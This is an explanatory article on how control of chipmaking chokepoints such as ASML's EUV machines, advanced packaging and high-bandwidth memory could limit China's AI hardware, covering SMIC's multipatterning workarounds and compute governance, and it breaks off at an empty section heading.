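# How long control of chipmaking machines, plants and materials can limit who builds AI hardware

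## What a chokepoint in chipmaking is

Companies train and run advanced AI on specialised processors that very few firms know how to make. Those firms depend on a few suppliers of machines, materials and memory, most of them in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A step in the supply chain is a chokepoint when so few suppliers control it that they, or their governments, can stop others from completing the product. The United States began using several chokepoints against China's AI industry in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions in 2023. China's response is indigenisation, which means replacing foreign machines, parts and materials with domestic ones.

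It is fairly easy to show that the chokepoints exist, but much harder to predict how long they will last, which depends on what happens at each step between a chip's design and a working data centre.

### From design to data centre

*Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) traces, step by step, how the H100 is made. The H100 is an AI processor that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, and its successors are made in much the same way.

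Chipmaking starts with a design. Nvidia's engineers decide what the chip should do, turn that into an abstract model of its logic, and use design software to translate the model into a physical layout of about 80 billion transistors, the electrical switches that do the computing. This takes a year or more. The layout must suit one particular factory process, because the factory supplies the design rules. Nvidia, the leading firm in AI processors, owns no chip factory. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, puts the leading firm's share of AI processors at about 86 percent. Three companies (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens) hold 74 percent of the market for the design software.

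The layout then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon. Five firms sell 90 percent of the wafers. Before production starts, a mask maker, often a department of the company that runs the fab, writes the layout onto photomasks. A photomask works like a stencil for light, but its pattern differs from the wanted shape to correct for the way light spreads.

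Lithography prints the pattern on the wafer. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, exposes it to ultraviolet light patterned by the mask, and develops it, which leaves gaps in the coating. Etching tools cut away the material under the gaps. Deposition tools add the next film, and other tools implant impurities, polish the wafer and clean it. The fab repeats this cycle through hundreds of steps, first for the transistors and then for the metal wiring above them. Five companies sell about 70 percent of this equipment: ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

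The size of the smallest features a machine can print depends heavily on the light it uses. Immersion DUV machines use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), focused through water. To make finer lines than one exposure allows, a fab can use multipatterning, which builds a single fine layer from several coarser exposures or from self-aligned etching steps. With this technique, a fab can use DUV machines to reach about the 7 nm process node. EUV machines, which only ASML makes, use extreme-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and need less multipatterning.

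A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, named as a length such as 3 nm. A smaller number means denser and more efficient chips, but it is no longer a measured length. At the 3 nm node, some transistor features are about 5 nm wide, and TSMC's version fits an estimated 216 million transistors into a square millimetre.

TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes the H100. It is by far the largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). It had 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

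Those shares cover chips of every generation, which makes the two runners-up, Samsung and SMIC, look more alike than they are. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) recorded that Samsung and Intel both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. SMIC has to work without EUV machines. A customer who wants the most advanced chips therefore has at most three companies to choose from, and their capacity is short. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributes part of the second quarter's record revenue to continuing supply constraints in advanced processes for AI.

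A company needs more than the right machines to join this group. Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, usually starts low on a new process and rises as engineers refine it. When Samsung and TSMC began mass production at 3 nm, a few months apart, Samsung's reported yield was 10 to 20 percent and TSMC's was 60 to 80 percent. Both companies buy their EUV machines from ASML. Samsung switched to a harder transistor design at 3 nm, which probably explains part of the gap. Some of the rest presumably comes from differences in tacit knowledge, skill that people cannot fully write down.

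The processor also needs memory. Memory speed has lagged behind processor speed for years, so chip designers now place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside an AI processor to feed it data fast enough. HBM is a stack of ordinary memory chips, called DRAM, with vertical connections running through it. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make essentially all of it. In the packaging step, TSMC mounts the H100's processor and six HBM stacks on a shared base that carries signals between them. TSMC does about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging of this kind.

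The finished component goes onto a circuit board, four to eight of these boards go into a server, and thousands of servers go into a data centre. Many AI developers rent this hardware, and the three largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) have 63 percent of the rental market.

### Putting a number on concentration

Percentages like these are hard to compare, since some describe one firm and others three or five. Akimitsu puts the steps on a common scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squared market shares:

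HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

where each s is one supplier's share in percent. Ten equal firms give 10 × 10² = 1,000. A monopoly gives 100² = 10,000, the maximum. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, which is often easier to picture. Akimitsu's figures, as of July 2026, come out like this:

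| Step | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip-design software | three firms, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud computing | three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |

The packaging figure is 90 squared. Akimitsu leaves out the squares of small suppliers that the data lump together, so the true value is a little higher.

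Control of a chokepoint in chipmaking gives power mostly because the controller can refuse to supply an input. Higher prices, economists' usual worry about a dominant supplier, are often a smaller problem. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ percent, and θ is tiny for many inputs to a chip. But a factory that cannot get the input at all cannot make the product.

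A high index shows that buyers depend on a few suppliers now, but not how long they will. In the memory market, for example, the index has moved a lot while the dependence has not changed. Akimitsu's 4,174 matches the revenue shares for the last quarter of 2025 in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, which were 57, 22 and 21 percent. The shares for the second quarter of 2025 give 4,762, and those for the second quarter of 2026 give 3,913. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reported an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter of 2026. None of this made any difference to a Chinese firm under export controls, because the same three companies still held the market.

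The opposite can also happen, because a firm about to enter a market doesn't affect the index until it sells something. The Chinese memory maker CXMT does not appear in the HBM shares, but its share of all DRAM revenue rose from 4 percent to 10 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, by Counterpoint's count, before slipping to 9 percent in the third, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Whether CXMT can turn ordinary memory into competitive HBM depends on engineering, which market shares don't measure.

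Two steps can also have nearly the same index even though one is much easier for new suppliers to enter. Gallium, a metal that some chips need, scores 9,804, almost as high as EUV lithography, because China produces about 99 percent of it. But gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining, and Akimitsu points out that Western refineries could recover it by adding equipment to existing plants. EUV lithography took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, and nobody can add it to an existing plant in that way.

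### Why compute looks governable

This supply chain also matters to people who worry about AI itself, and not only about trade or military rivalry. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for governing AI through compute, the computing power used to train and run it. They argued that compute has four properties that make it useful for governance.

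Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s uses more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking or cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds the chips can keep other people off them, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a known speed in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The compute used in training is a total, so it is measured in FLOP. The supply chain for compute is also very concentrated, which makes the other three properties easier to use.

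Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four and rated data, algorithms and talent high on none. A published algorithm is hard to restrict because anyone can easily copy it. They give the example of the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. A finished AI model is also hard to contain, because thieves can steal it and a copy runs on far less hardware than its training needed. The researchers therefore want some control before training, and hardware is the most practical place to apply it.

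They also conceded that the concentration of supply could change over time. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, goes further and argues that the window is already narrowing. Many proposals for international AI agreements rely on chips that can record or limit their own use, which do not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years to get them into wide use, so a chokepoint would have to last five and a half to eight years to be useful to these proposals. Detectability may weaken in the meantime, since start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines spread across continents. Those models are small compared with the largest ones, but training them this way was not practical a few years ago.

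### Keeping a lead and denying a capability

Arguments about chip controls often treat two different aims as one. The first is keeping a lead over a rival in compute. The second is denying a capability, which means keeping the rival below some fixed level that would be dangerous. The level that matters most is the one needed for dangerous training, which is training a model that could cause catastrophic harm or substantially help to build one that could.

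Keeping a large lead over a rival is very different from keeping the rival below a dangerous level of compute, as a rough calculation shows. Sastry and colleagues give a doubling time of about six months for the compute in the largest training runs since 2010. Suppose a leading country keeps up that pace and controls hold its rival to a tenth of the leader's compute. That lead could last indefinitely, but a factor of ten is only about 3.3 doublings, so the rival would reach any given level of compute, including a dangerous one, roughly twenty months after the leader.

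Better methods and data let a model reach the same capability with less compute. This algorithmic progress makes denial even harder, because it reduces the amount of hardware needed for a dangerous model. It erodes a lead less, since the leader can use the same improvements. Similarly, a control that lets some smuggled chips through may still preserve a large lead, but it fails at denial once those chips are enough for one dangerous training run.

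### Three clocks

How long control can last depends on three spans of time, or clocks:

- the time until a rival can build the machines itself;
- the time until lesser chips suffice, either because the rival can put enough of them together or because the training it wants to do has come to need less compute;
- the time for which the supplier states keep cooperating.

They all run at once, and control lasts only as long as the shortest of them.

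Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival needs twenty-five years to build its own EUV machine, that less advanced chips will be good enough to train dangerous AI in ten, and that the supplier states stop cooperating after six. Control then lasts six years, and a new restriction that delayed the rival's EUV machine by another decade would not extend it. The difficulty of EUV lithography therefore doesn't by itself show that control will last for decades.

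If the controls aim to deny a rival a capability, the date when lesser chips become good enough is critical, because the rival can then do what the controls were meant to prevent. The date matters much less if the aim is to keep a lead, since a rival that can barely manage a given training run on older chips is still behind.

Grunewald and Phenicie note that cutting Chinese firms off from foreign suppliers gives them a reason to develop domestic replacements, so a control can speed up the work that will eventually make it ineffective. A modern fab takes about three years and 10 billion dollars to build, but the machines inside it take longer to replicate because they draw on specialist industries in half a dozen countries. A rival needs to master those industries only while the countries refuse to sell. If the Netherlands decided to license exports of EUV machines to China, China could buy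 them, however long it would take to build its own.

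## Why one company makes the most advanced lithography machines

A Dutch refusal is so effective because no other company sells EUV machines. ASML has never delivered one to China. American pressure stopped the first planned shipment, to SMIC in 2019, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*. How long ASML's monopoly can last depends on why it exists. The usual explanation, that the machines are extraordinarily hard to build, is true but incomplete. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese firms that once led the lithography market, also worked on EUV for years, and money was a major reason they gave up.

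### What a shorter wavelength buys

The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 presents as the technical basis of its machines:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the optics gather and focus that light, and a wider cone of light gives a higher number. The factor k₁ covers everything else that affects the print, such as the lighting of the mask and the chemistry of the coating. Engineers have pushed k₁ down for decades, but for a pattern of evenly spaced lines it cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Putting 0.25 into the formula gives the best case for each kind of machine:

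| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm |

Real machines do a little worse than this. Multipatterning gets a DUV machine below its limit, at the price of extra steps.

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the DUV light in immersion machines, but EUV machines print features only 3.5 times smaller because their numerical aperture (NA) is lower. Immersion machines reach an NA above 1 because water lets them focus light more tightly than air would. EUV machines work in a vacuum, so they can't use water this way. ASML therefore spent almost ten years developing a high-NA EUV machine, which it expects chipmakers to start using for mass production in 2027.

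Earlier changes of wavelength were much smaller. The industry cut the wavelength by about a third, from 365 nm to 248 nm, and then by about a fifth, to 193 nm, and it could keep using lenses. The move to 13.5 nm cut it by 93 percent. Glass lenses do not work at that wavelength, so ASML had to design a new kind of machine.

### Inside the machine

The machine makes its light from tin. According to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), it fires 50,000 droplets of tin a second through a vacuum chamber, each 30 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, and a powerful laser hits every one. A first, weaker pulse flattens the droplet into a disc. A second pulse turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons, and the plasma gives off light at 13.5 nm. The German company Trumpf makes the laser. Cymer, a San Diego firm owned by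 ASML, makes the light source around it, and the Dutch company VDL makes the chamber.

The source has to be very bright because most of the light never reaches the wafer. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. An ordinary mirror would also absorb most of the light, so each EUV mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick and spaced so that their reflections add up. Even a good EUV mirror loses about 30 percent of the light, so after ten reflections only about 3 percent (0.7¹⁰) is left.

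A brighter light source lets an EUV machine expose wafers faster, and a fab can make money with the machine only if it is fast enough. The latest version of ASML's standard EUV machine exposes 220 wafers an hour, 37 percent more than its predecessor, partly because its light source is stronger. In April 2025 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, which it expects will make faster machines possible.

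One set of mirrors shapes the light and sends it to the photomask, which is also a mirror, with a light-absorbing pattern on top. Two Japanese companies, AGC and Hoya, make the blank masks, and a few Japanese, American and European firms make the tools that write, inspect and repair the patterns. A flaw in the mask can reappear on every chip, so mask inspection is a separate business. A second set of mirrors then shrinks the pattern and projects it onto the wafer.

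Only Zeiss, the German optics company, makes these mirrors to the standard ASML needs. If a mirror were enlarged to the size of the Earth, its biggest bump would be about as high as a toy car, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. The optical system of a high-NA machine contains around 65,000 parts and takes a year to produce. Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that developing it took more than 10 million working hours.

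The light forms the pattern in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Most suppliers of EUV resist are Japanese, including JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo. Both the mask and the wafer move during the exposure. ASML's team in Connecticut builds the stage that holds the mask, and this stage has to accelerate extremely fast. VDL supplies the stage under the wafer, which checks and corrects its position 20,000 times a second and stays accurate to within a nanometre. It needs that accuracy because each of a chip's dozens of layers must line up with the one below.

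ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that the people who worked on the light source mostly don't know how the optics work. No engineer, and probably no company, could write down how to build an entire machine.

### A network that belongs to ASML

ASML counted 5,100 suppliers in 2025 and estimates that it buys about 80 percent of its materials from outside the company. The supplier count covers everything ASML buys for all its products, though it is often cited as a measure of how hard EUV is to copy. For one EUV machine, VerWey lists 100,000 parts, 3,000 cables, 40,000 bolts and two kilometres of hose. Nikkei Asia puts the high-NA machine at millions of components, so the totals depend on what each source counts as a component.

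Parts with only one possible source matter more than the totals. ASML writes that EUV parts are often so complex and unusual that a second supplier would make no economic sense. Its most important supplier of this kind is Carl Zeiss SMT, a Zeiss subsidiary that provides all of ASML's lenses and mirrors under an exclusive arrangement. ASML bought nearly a quarter of Zeiss SMT in 2016. The number of machines ASML can build depends on how many sets of optics Zeiss SMT can deliver, and ASML says that if deliveries stopped for long, it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business.

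This dependence also keeps competitors out. ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. A newcomer would therefore need suppliers equivalent to Zeiss and Trumpf. Because the parts come from several countries, several governments can withhold them. Even if the Dutch government lifted its restrictions, the United States could still restrict light sources from San Diego, and Germany could restrict mirrors and lasers.

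Chipmakers still depend on ASML after they buy its machines. ASML's engineers help set up the machines and maintain them regularly, and heise online notes that a Chinese fab would get little use out of an EUV machine without that support.

### How ASML came to be alone

In 1986, Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT told a conference that he had formed an image by reflecting extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which researchers then called soft X-rays. He recalled that the audience seemed unwilling to believe him. American researchers who proposed something similar to their government that year got a scathing review. Work on the idea continued mainly in American national laboratories. After the Department of Energy's funding ran out, Intel led the founding in 1997 of EUV LLC, a consortium of chip companies that committed $250 million to the laboratories' work.

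An industry task force ranked EUV only fourth among the possible successors to DUV that same year. Canon had invested heavily in a form of X-ray lithography and Nikon in an electron-based method, and both methods failed. ASML succeeded partly because it backed the technology that turned out to work, although it also had to abandon an electron project of its own in 2001.

Politics also helped ASML. Japanese companies were major rivals of the American chip industry in the 1990s, and the American government would not let EUV LLC license its technology to them. It let ASML join in 1999, after the company promised to build a factory in the United States and to buy 55 percent of the components for its future EUV machines from American suppliers. The former head of EUV LLC later wrote that excluding the Japanese companies had prevented real competition in EUV from developing. If that is right, the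 monopoly is partly a result of American policy, not just of physics and economics.

The work then took much longer than planned. EUV LLC had once promised a machine ready for fabs in 2004, but it closed that year having finished only a prototype. In 2005, a keynote speaker at a conference predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV. ASML shipped its first two demonstration machines in 2006, to research centres in Belgium and New York State, and one of them produced the first EUV test chips in 2008. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009. In 2010, ASML delivered a pre-production machine to Samsung for 120 million dollars, whereas in 2001 ASML and Nikon had talked of 15 to 20 million. Nikon gave up in 2011 because of the cost.

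ASML was also running short of money, and its customers rescued the project. In 2012 Intel committed 4 billion dollars to buy ASML shares and fund the research, and Samsung and TSMC committed 1 billion each. The light source was still too weak, so ASML agreed late that year to buy Cymer for 2.5 billion dollars, and completed the purchase in 2013. Samsung and TSMC shipped the first products made with EUV in 2019, and TSMC began using it for 5 nm chips in 2020. ASML needed 13 years to get from the first demonstration machine to commercial use, even with the help of the world's best suppliers and chipmakers.

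### Why there is no second supplier

Orders now exceed what ASML can deliver. In October 2026 the company reported record quarterly sales of 11.7 billion euros with a gross margin of 57.5 percent, and said its planned output would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). That plan already included 30 percent more capacity in 2027 and possibly another 30 percent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). ASML can't expand much faster because Zeiss and Trumpf have to expand with it, as heise online's *Lithography systems* noted earlier in the year. In most industries, waiting customers and margins like these would attract competitors. A few start-ups are working on other light sources, but no established company has returned to EUV.

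One reason is that there are few customers, and fewer than there used to be. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern wrote mostly in 2012 and has updated since, lists the cost of a fab as about 1.5 billion dollars in 1998, 2 billion in 2004, 3 billion in 2007 and 5 billion in 2010. The cost therefore doubled about every seven years. "Rock's law", an old rule of thumb that the cost of chipmaking tools doubles every four years, would have given 12 billion by 2010. Costs kept rising, and in 2017 the head of the American foundry GlobalFoundries estimated that a fab at the 5 nm node would cost 14 to 18 billion dollars. Twenty companies made chips at the 130 nm node, only five did at the 22 and 20 nm nodes, and at most three offer the most advanced chips today. ASML's two largest customers accounted for 38 percent of its sales in 2025.

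EUV machines have few customers, so few machines are sold. In the early years, demand was in the tens per year. A company entering this market must pay for all the development before it sells anything, and can spread that cost over only a small number of sales. The cost of keeping up is also rising, as ASML spent 4.7 billion euros on research and development in 2025, up from 2 billion in 2019.

The incumbent's experience makes the entrant's position worse. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. Economists call this an experience curve, and Gwern cites a study that found it in more than 60 technologies. Suppose each doubling cuts the cost of an EUV machine by 20 percent, a rate invented for illustration. A company building its 256th machine is five doublings ahead of one building its 8th, so its cost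 per machine is 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the newcomer's. The newcomer would have to sell at a large loss for years.

Chipmakers wanted a second supplier of EUV machines. Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to get Nikon to commit fully to EUV, but Nikon still dropped the technology. Nikon also sells immersion DUV machines, which are older and better understood, yet ASML had 98.7 percent of that market in 2024. Even with these machines, buyers tend to move to whichever supplier is ahead, and EUV is an extreme case of the same pattern.

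### Would the concentration survive regulation?

Gwern's essay asked whether governments could slow down computing by regulating fabs. It argues that large fabs are far more efficient than small ones. If companies tried to avoid regulation by building many small fabs out of the regulator's reach, they would make worse chips at much higher prices. This would slow the industry down, as the regulator wanted. On this view, the industry is concentrated because of basic economics and will stay that way as long as those economics hold.

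Gwern also quotes a 2003 paper in which the American senator Joseph Lieberman said that building the Pentagon its own advanced fab would likely be "both expensive and ineffective". Such a fab might keep up for a generation or two, but it would then fall behind because it would miss the advances that commercial firms make by selling to everyone.

The argument is convincing about small producers, since nobody is going to make EUV machines in a workshop. But economies of scale don't rule out a second large producer with a large market of its own, and export controls help to create such a market. Gwern imagined rules that apply everywhere, whereas controls on China bind only one side and leave Chinese toolmakers with customers who cannot buy the best foreign machines. Buyers in China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2025, or about 9.5 billion euros, even though those sales included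 no EUV machines. AI Futures Project thinks Chinese demand for EUV machines could exceed 100 a year, several times the demand that ASML relied on at first. Gwern did not expect concentration to restrain China either, and discussed a projection that Chinese processors would match Intel's by 2031 and called the chance of China agreeing to limits remote.

A state also doesn't need to make a profit, and most companies stayed away because they feared losing money. The third phase of China's main state chip fund has 344 billion yuan (48 billion dollars). That is almost nine times ASML's yearly research budget, although the fund has to cover the whole chip industry and ASML's budget leaves out a great deal of research done by its suppliers. A government that wanted the chips for strategic reasons could also bear high production costs. Lithography makes up nearly a quarter of the world's spending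 on chipmaking equipment. If a Chinese machine cost three times as much as ASML's, as in the example above, a fab's total equipment bill would rise by about half, which a commercial chipmaker with competitors could not survive for long.

Money can't easily buy experience in running the machines. ASML found many of the problems with its machines only when customers used them daily to expose real wafers, and TSMC's engineers worked so closely with ASML's that a TSMC manager described them as one team. Chinese chipmakers have less experience at the frontier, and they have avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could get foreign ones. Senator Lieberman's point probably holds here in a weaker form. A state programme can get a machine to work and still remain a generation or two behind indefinitely. That would preserve a lead over China, but it might not keep China from gaining a dangerous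 capability.

### Earlier leaders

Other companies led the lithography market before ASML. American firms invented the process for making chips in the late 1950s, and two of them, Perkin-Elmer and GCA, dominated the market in the 1970s. They lost it to Japan during the 1980s, though it is hard to name one year. Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988, and by the mid-1990s Nikon and Canon led worldwide sales. The next change dates more clearly to 2001, when ASML, then second in the market, completed its purchase of Silicon Valley Group's lithography business, which was fourth. The deal made ASML the largest supplier in the world and left the United States without a lithography company. ASML has had a monopoly in EUV since Nikon's exit in 2011.

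The American lead ended within a few decades, and the Japanese lead lasted perhaps fifteen years. ASML has now led for 25 years. Nikon and Canon lost their lead when the industry had to choose a new technology and they chose badly, although in 1995 their experience, their customers and the support of a rich government might well have made them look unbeatable. ASML could lose its lead too if another way of making EUV light or printing chips turned out to be much better.

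China's position differs from that of these earlier challengers. ASML rose with German optics, help from American laboratories, an American light source, and money from its American, Korean and Taiwanese customers. Nikon could sell to Intel and attend the same international conferences. A Chinese company has to do without most of this or get it indirectly. No company on record has taken the lead, or even caught up, while cut off from the leading suppliers and customers.

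Nikon and ASML had to offer something better than the machines their customers were already buying, but a Chinese EUV machine would only have to be better than none. Didier Scemama, an analyst at Bank of America, told Nikkei Asia that China might make some progress in five, ten or fifteen years, and that the result was very unlikely to compete with ASML's but would be "good enough for China". When EUV became too expensive, Nikon went back to selling DUV machines, and its shareholders were probably better off. The Chinese government has much less reason to give up on EUV, because although the embargo makes the work difficult, it also leaves China no other way to get the machines.

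## Making advanced chips without EUV machines

Chinese chipmakers are making advanced chips without waiting for a Chinese EUV machine. SMIC already sells phone processors whose transistors sit slightly closer together than those made with a TSMC process that uses EUV. It also makes AI processors for Huawei, the telecoms company that designs China's leading AI chips. It makes both by multipatterning on immersion DUV machines from ASML. This method raises costs and ruins more chips, and it relies on machines that China can't yet replace.

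### From one line to four

Engineers describe a pattern of parallel lines by its pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The 35.7 nm limit of an immersion machine is the width of a single line or gap, so the finest pitch it can print in one exposure is twice that, about 71 nm. Fabs usually stay nearer 80 nm. Some parts of a 7 nm chip need a pitch of 40 nm or less.

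Double exposure is the simplest way to make finer lines without an EUV machine. The fab prints every second line at a pitch of 80 nm, etches those lines into the wafer, and then uses a second mask to print the missing lines in the gaps. This gives a pitch of 40 nm, with lines and gaps each about 20 nm wide. But the two exposures have to line up. If the second lands 4 nm to one side, half the gaps shrink to 16 nm and the others grow to 24 nm, and the circuit may fail.

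Self-aligned double patterning gets two lines from a single exposure:

1. The fab prints ridges at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. A deposition tool covers them with a thin, even film.
3. An etching tool cuts straight down, which removes the film everywhere except on the sides of the ridges.
4. The fab removes the ridges. Two thin walls remain for each ridge, at a pitch of 40 nm, and they serve as the stencil for the next etch.

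The thickness of the film sets the position of the walls, and deposition tools control thickness more precisely than a lithography machine can align two exposures. Self-aligned quadruple patterning runs the same sequence twice, using the first set of walls as the ridges for the second. Each run halves the pitch, so a pattern exposed at a pitch of 128 nm goes to 64 nm and then 32 nm. SMIC's newest process seems to use this method for the fins, the upright strips of silicon that form the transistors.

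Both self-aligned methods produce only long, regular lines. Circuits need lines that stop and start, so the fab must add exposures to cut them, and each exposure must line up with the pattern already on the wafer.

SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, a January 2023 analysis by a chip research firm, applied the Rayleigh criterion to TSMC's 5 nm process, whose finest wires have a pitch of 28 nm. Quadruple patterning would start from a pitch of 4 × 28 = 112 nm, or lines 56 nm wide. For an immersion machine, this gives k₁ = 56 × 1.35 / 193 = 0.39, well above the floor of 0.25. At the floor, quadruple patterning would reach a pitch of about 18 nm. Even an older DUV machine that focuses its light through air could make the wires in TSMC's 7 nm process this way, with a k₁ of 0.385. Cost and errors become a problem for a fab with DUV machines well before resolution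 does.

### What the extra steps cost

Suppose a fab without EUV needs n extra steps, and each step leaves a given chip undamaged with probability p. If the failures are independent, the extra steps multiply the yield by pⁿ. For 30 extra steps, a number chosen for illustration, the result depends heavily on p:

| Success rate of each step | Share of chips that survive 30 extra steps |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 97% |
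| 99.5% | 86% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 98% | 55% |

Making chips without EUV raises their cost more through lost chips than through the extra steps. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) estimated that making 5 nm chips this way would raise the cost of lithography by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography is about 30 percent of the cost of processing a wafer, so the whole wafer would cost a little under 20 percent more. But if each wafer yields only 74 percent as many working chips, each working chip costs 1.2 / 0.74 = 1.6 times as much.

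Extra steps also take time. If each takes a day, including the wait for a free machine, 30 steps add a month to production. Customers can tolerate the delay, but the fab's engineers also have to wait a month longer to find out whether a change to the process worked, so yield improves more slowly.

The formula is too optimistic in treating p as fixed. The same small misalignment does more harm as the lines get closer together. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* notes that yield in the wiring layers can collapse once the errors exceed what the design tolerates. A process that looks feasible on paper could therefore produce hardly any working chips.

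### SMIC's three generations

SMIC began shipping 7 nm chips in about 2022, using a process it calls N+1. A chip made with its successor, N+2, appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023. SMIC uses its newest process, N+3, to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights identified the process by taking the chip apart, and its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classed N+3 as an improved 7 nm process that falls well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

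In a second teardown, SemiAnalysis's laboratory, the STEEL Team, cut through a Kirin 9030 and a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6 process, a late version of 7 nm that uses some EUV. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, report 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC's N+3 and 107.7 million for N6. SMIC needs harder patterning to reach this density. Its lowest layer of wires has a pitch of 32.5 nm, which is consistent with quadruple patterning, while TSMC's N6 needs only double patterning. SMIC's next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are about as fine as double patterning allows.

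The wires in that lowest layer are closer together than those in Intel's latest laptop chip, which have a pitch of 36 nm. But Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (2026) points out that Intel's process is still denser overall and much more energy-efficient. Efficiency is SMIC's bigger weakness. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more work on integer tests with 1 watt. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's design rather than SMIC's process.

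Patel, Ahmad and Xie predicted in 2023 that N+3 would be a true 5 nm process, with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, and would appear in 2025 or 2026. They were right about the date, but the density they predicted was too high. STEEL Team and colleagues now think that a future N+4 could reach 138 million, about the level of TSMC's 5 nm process from 2020. N+4 would need quadruple patterning on more layers, and they expect the step from N+3 to take longer than the one from N+2 to N+3. A later N+5 could reach 164 million by moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer.

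Huawei announced in May 2026 that it would stack layers of logic on top of each other and match the performance of 1.4 nm chips by 2031, according to Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026). Huawei calculates transistor density by counting the transistors in all the layers and dividing by the area of one, which makes the claim less impressive than it sounds. Its target for 2031 is 295 million transistors per square millimetre. Counted the same way, AMD's MI450X, an AI chip with two stacked layers from TSMC, has a theoretical density of 460 million in 2026. Stacking is a way around the lack of EUV, but companies with EUV can stack too.

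### How many of the chips work

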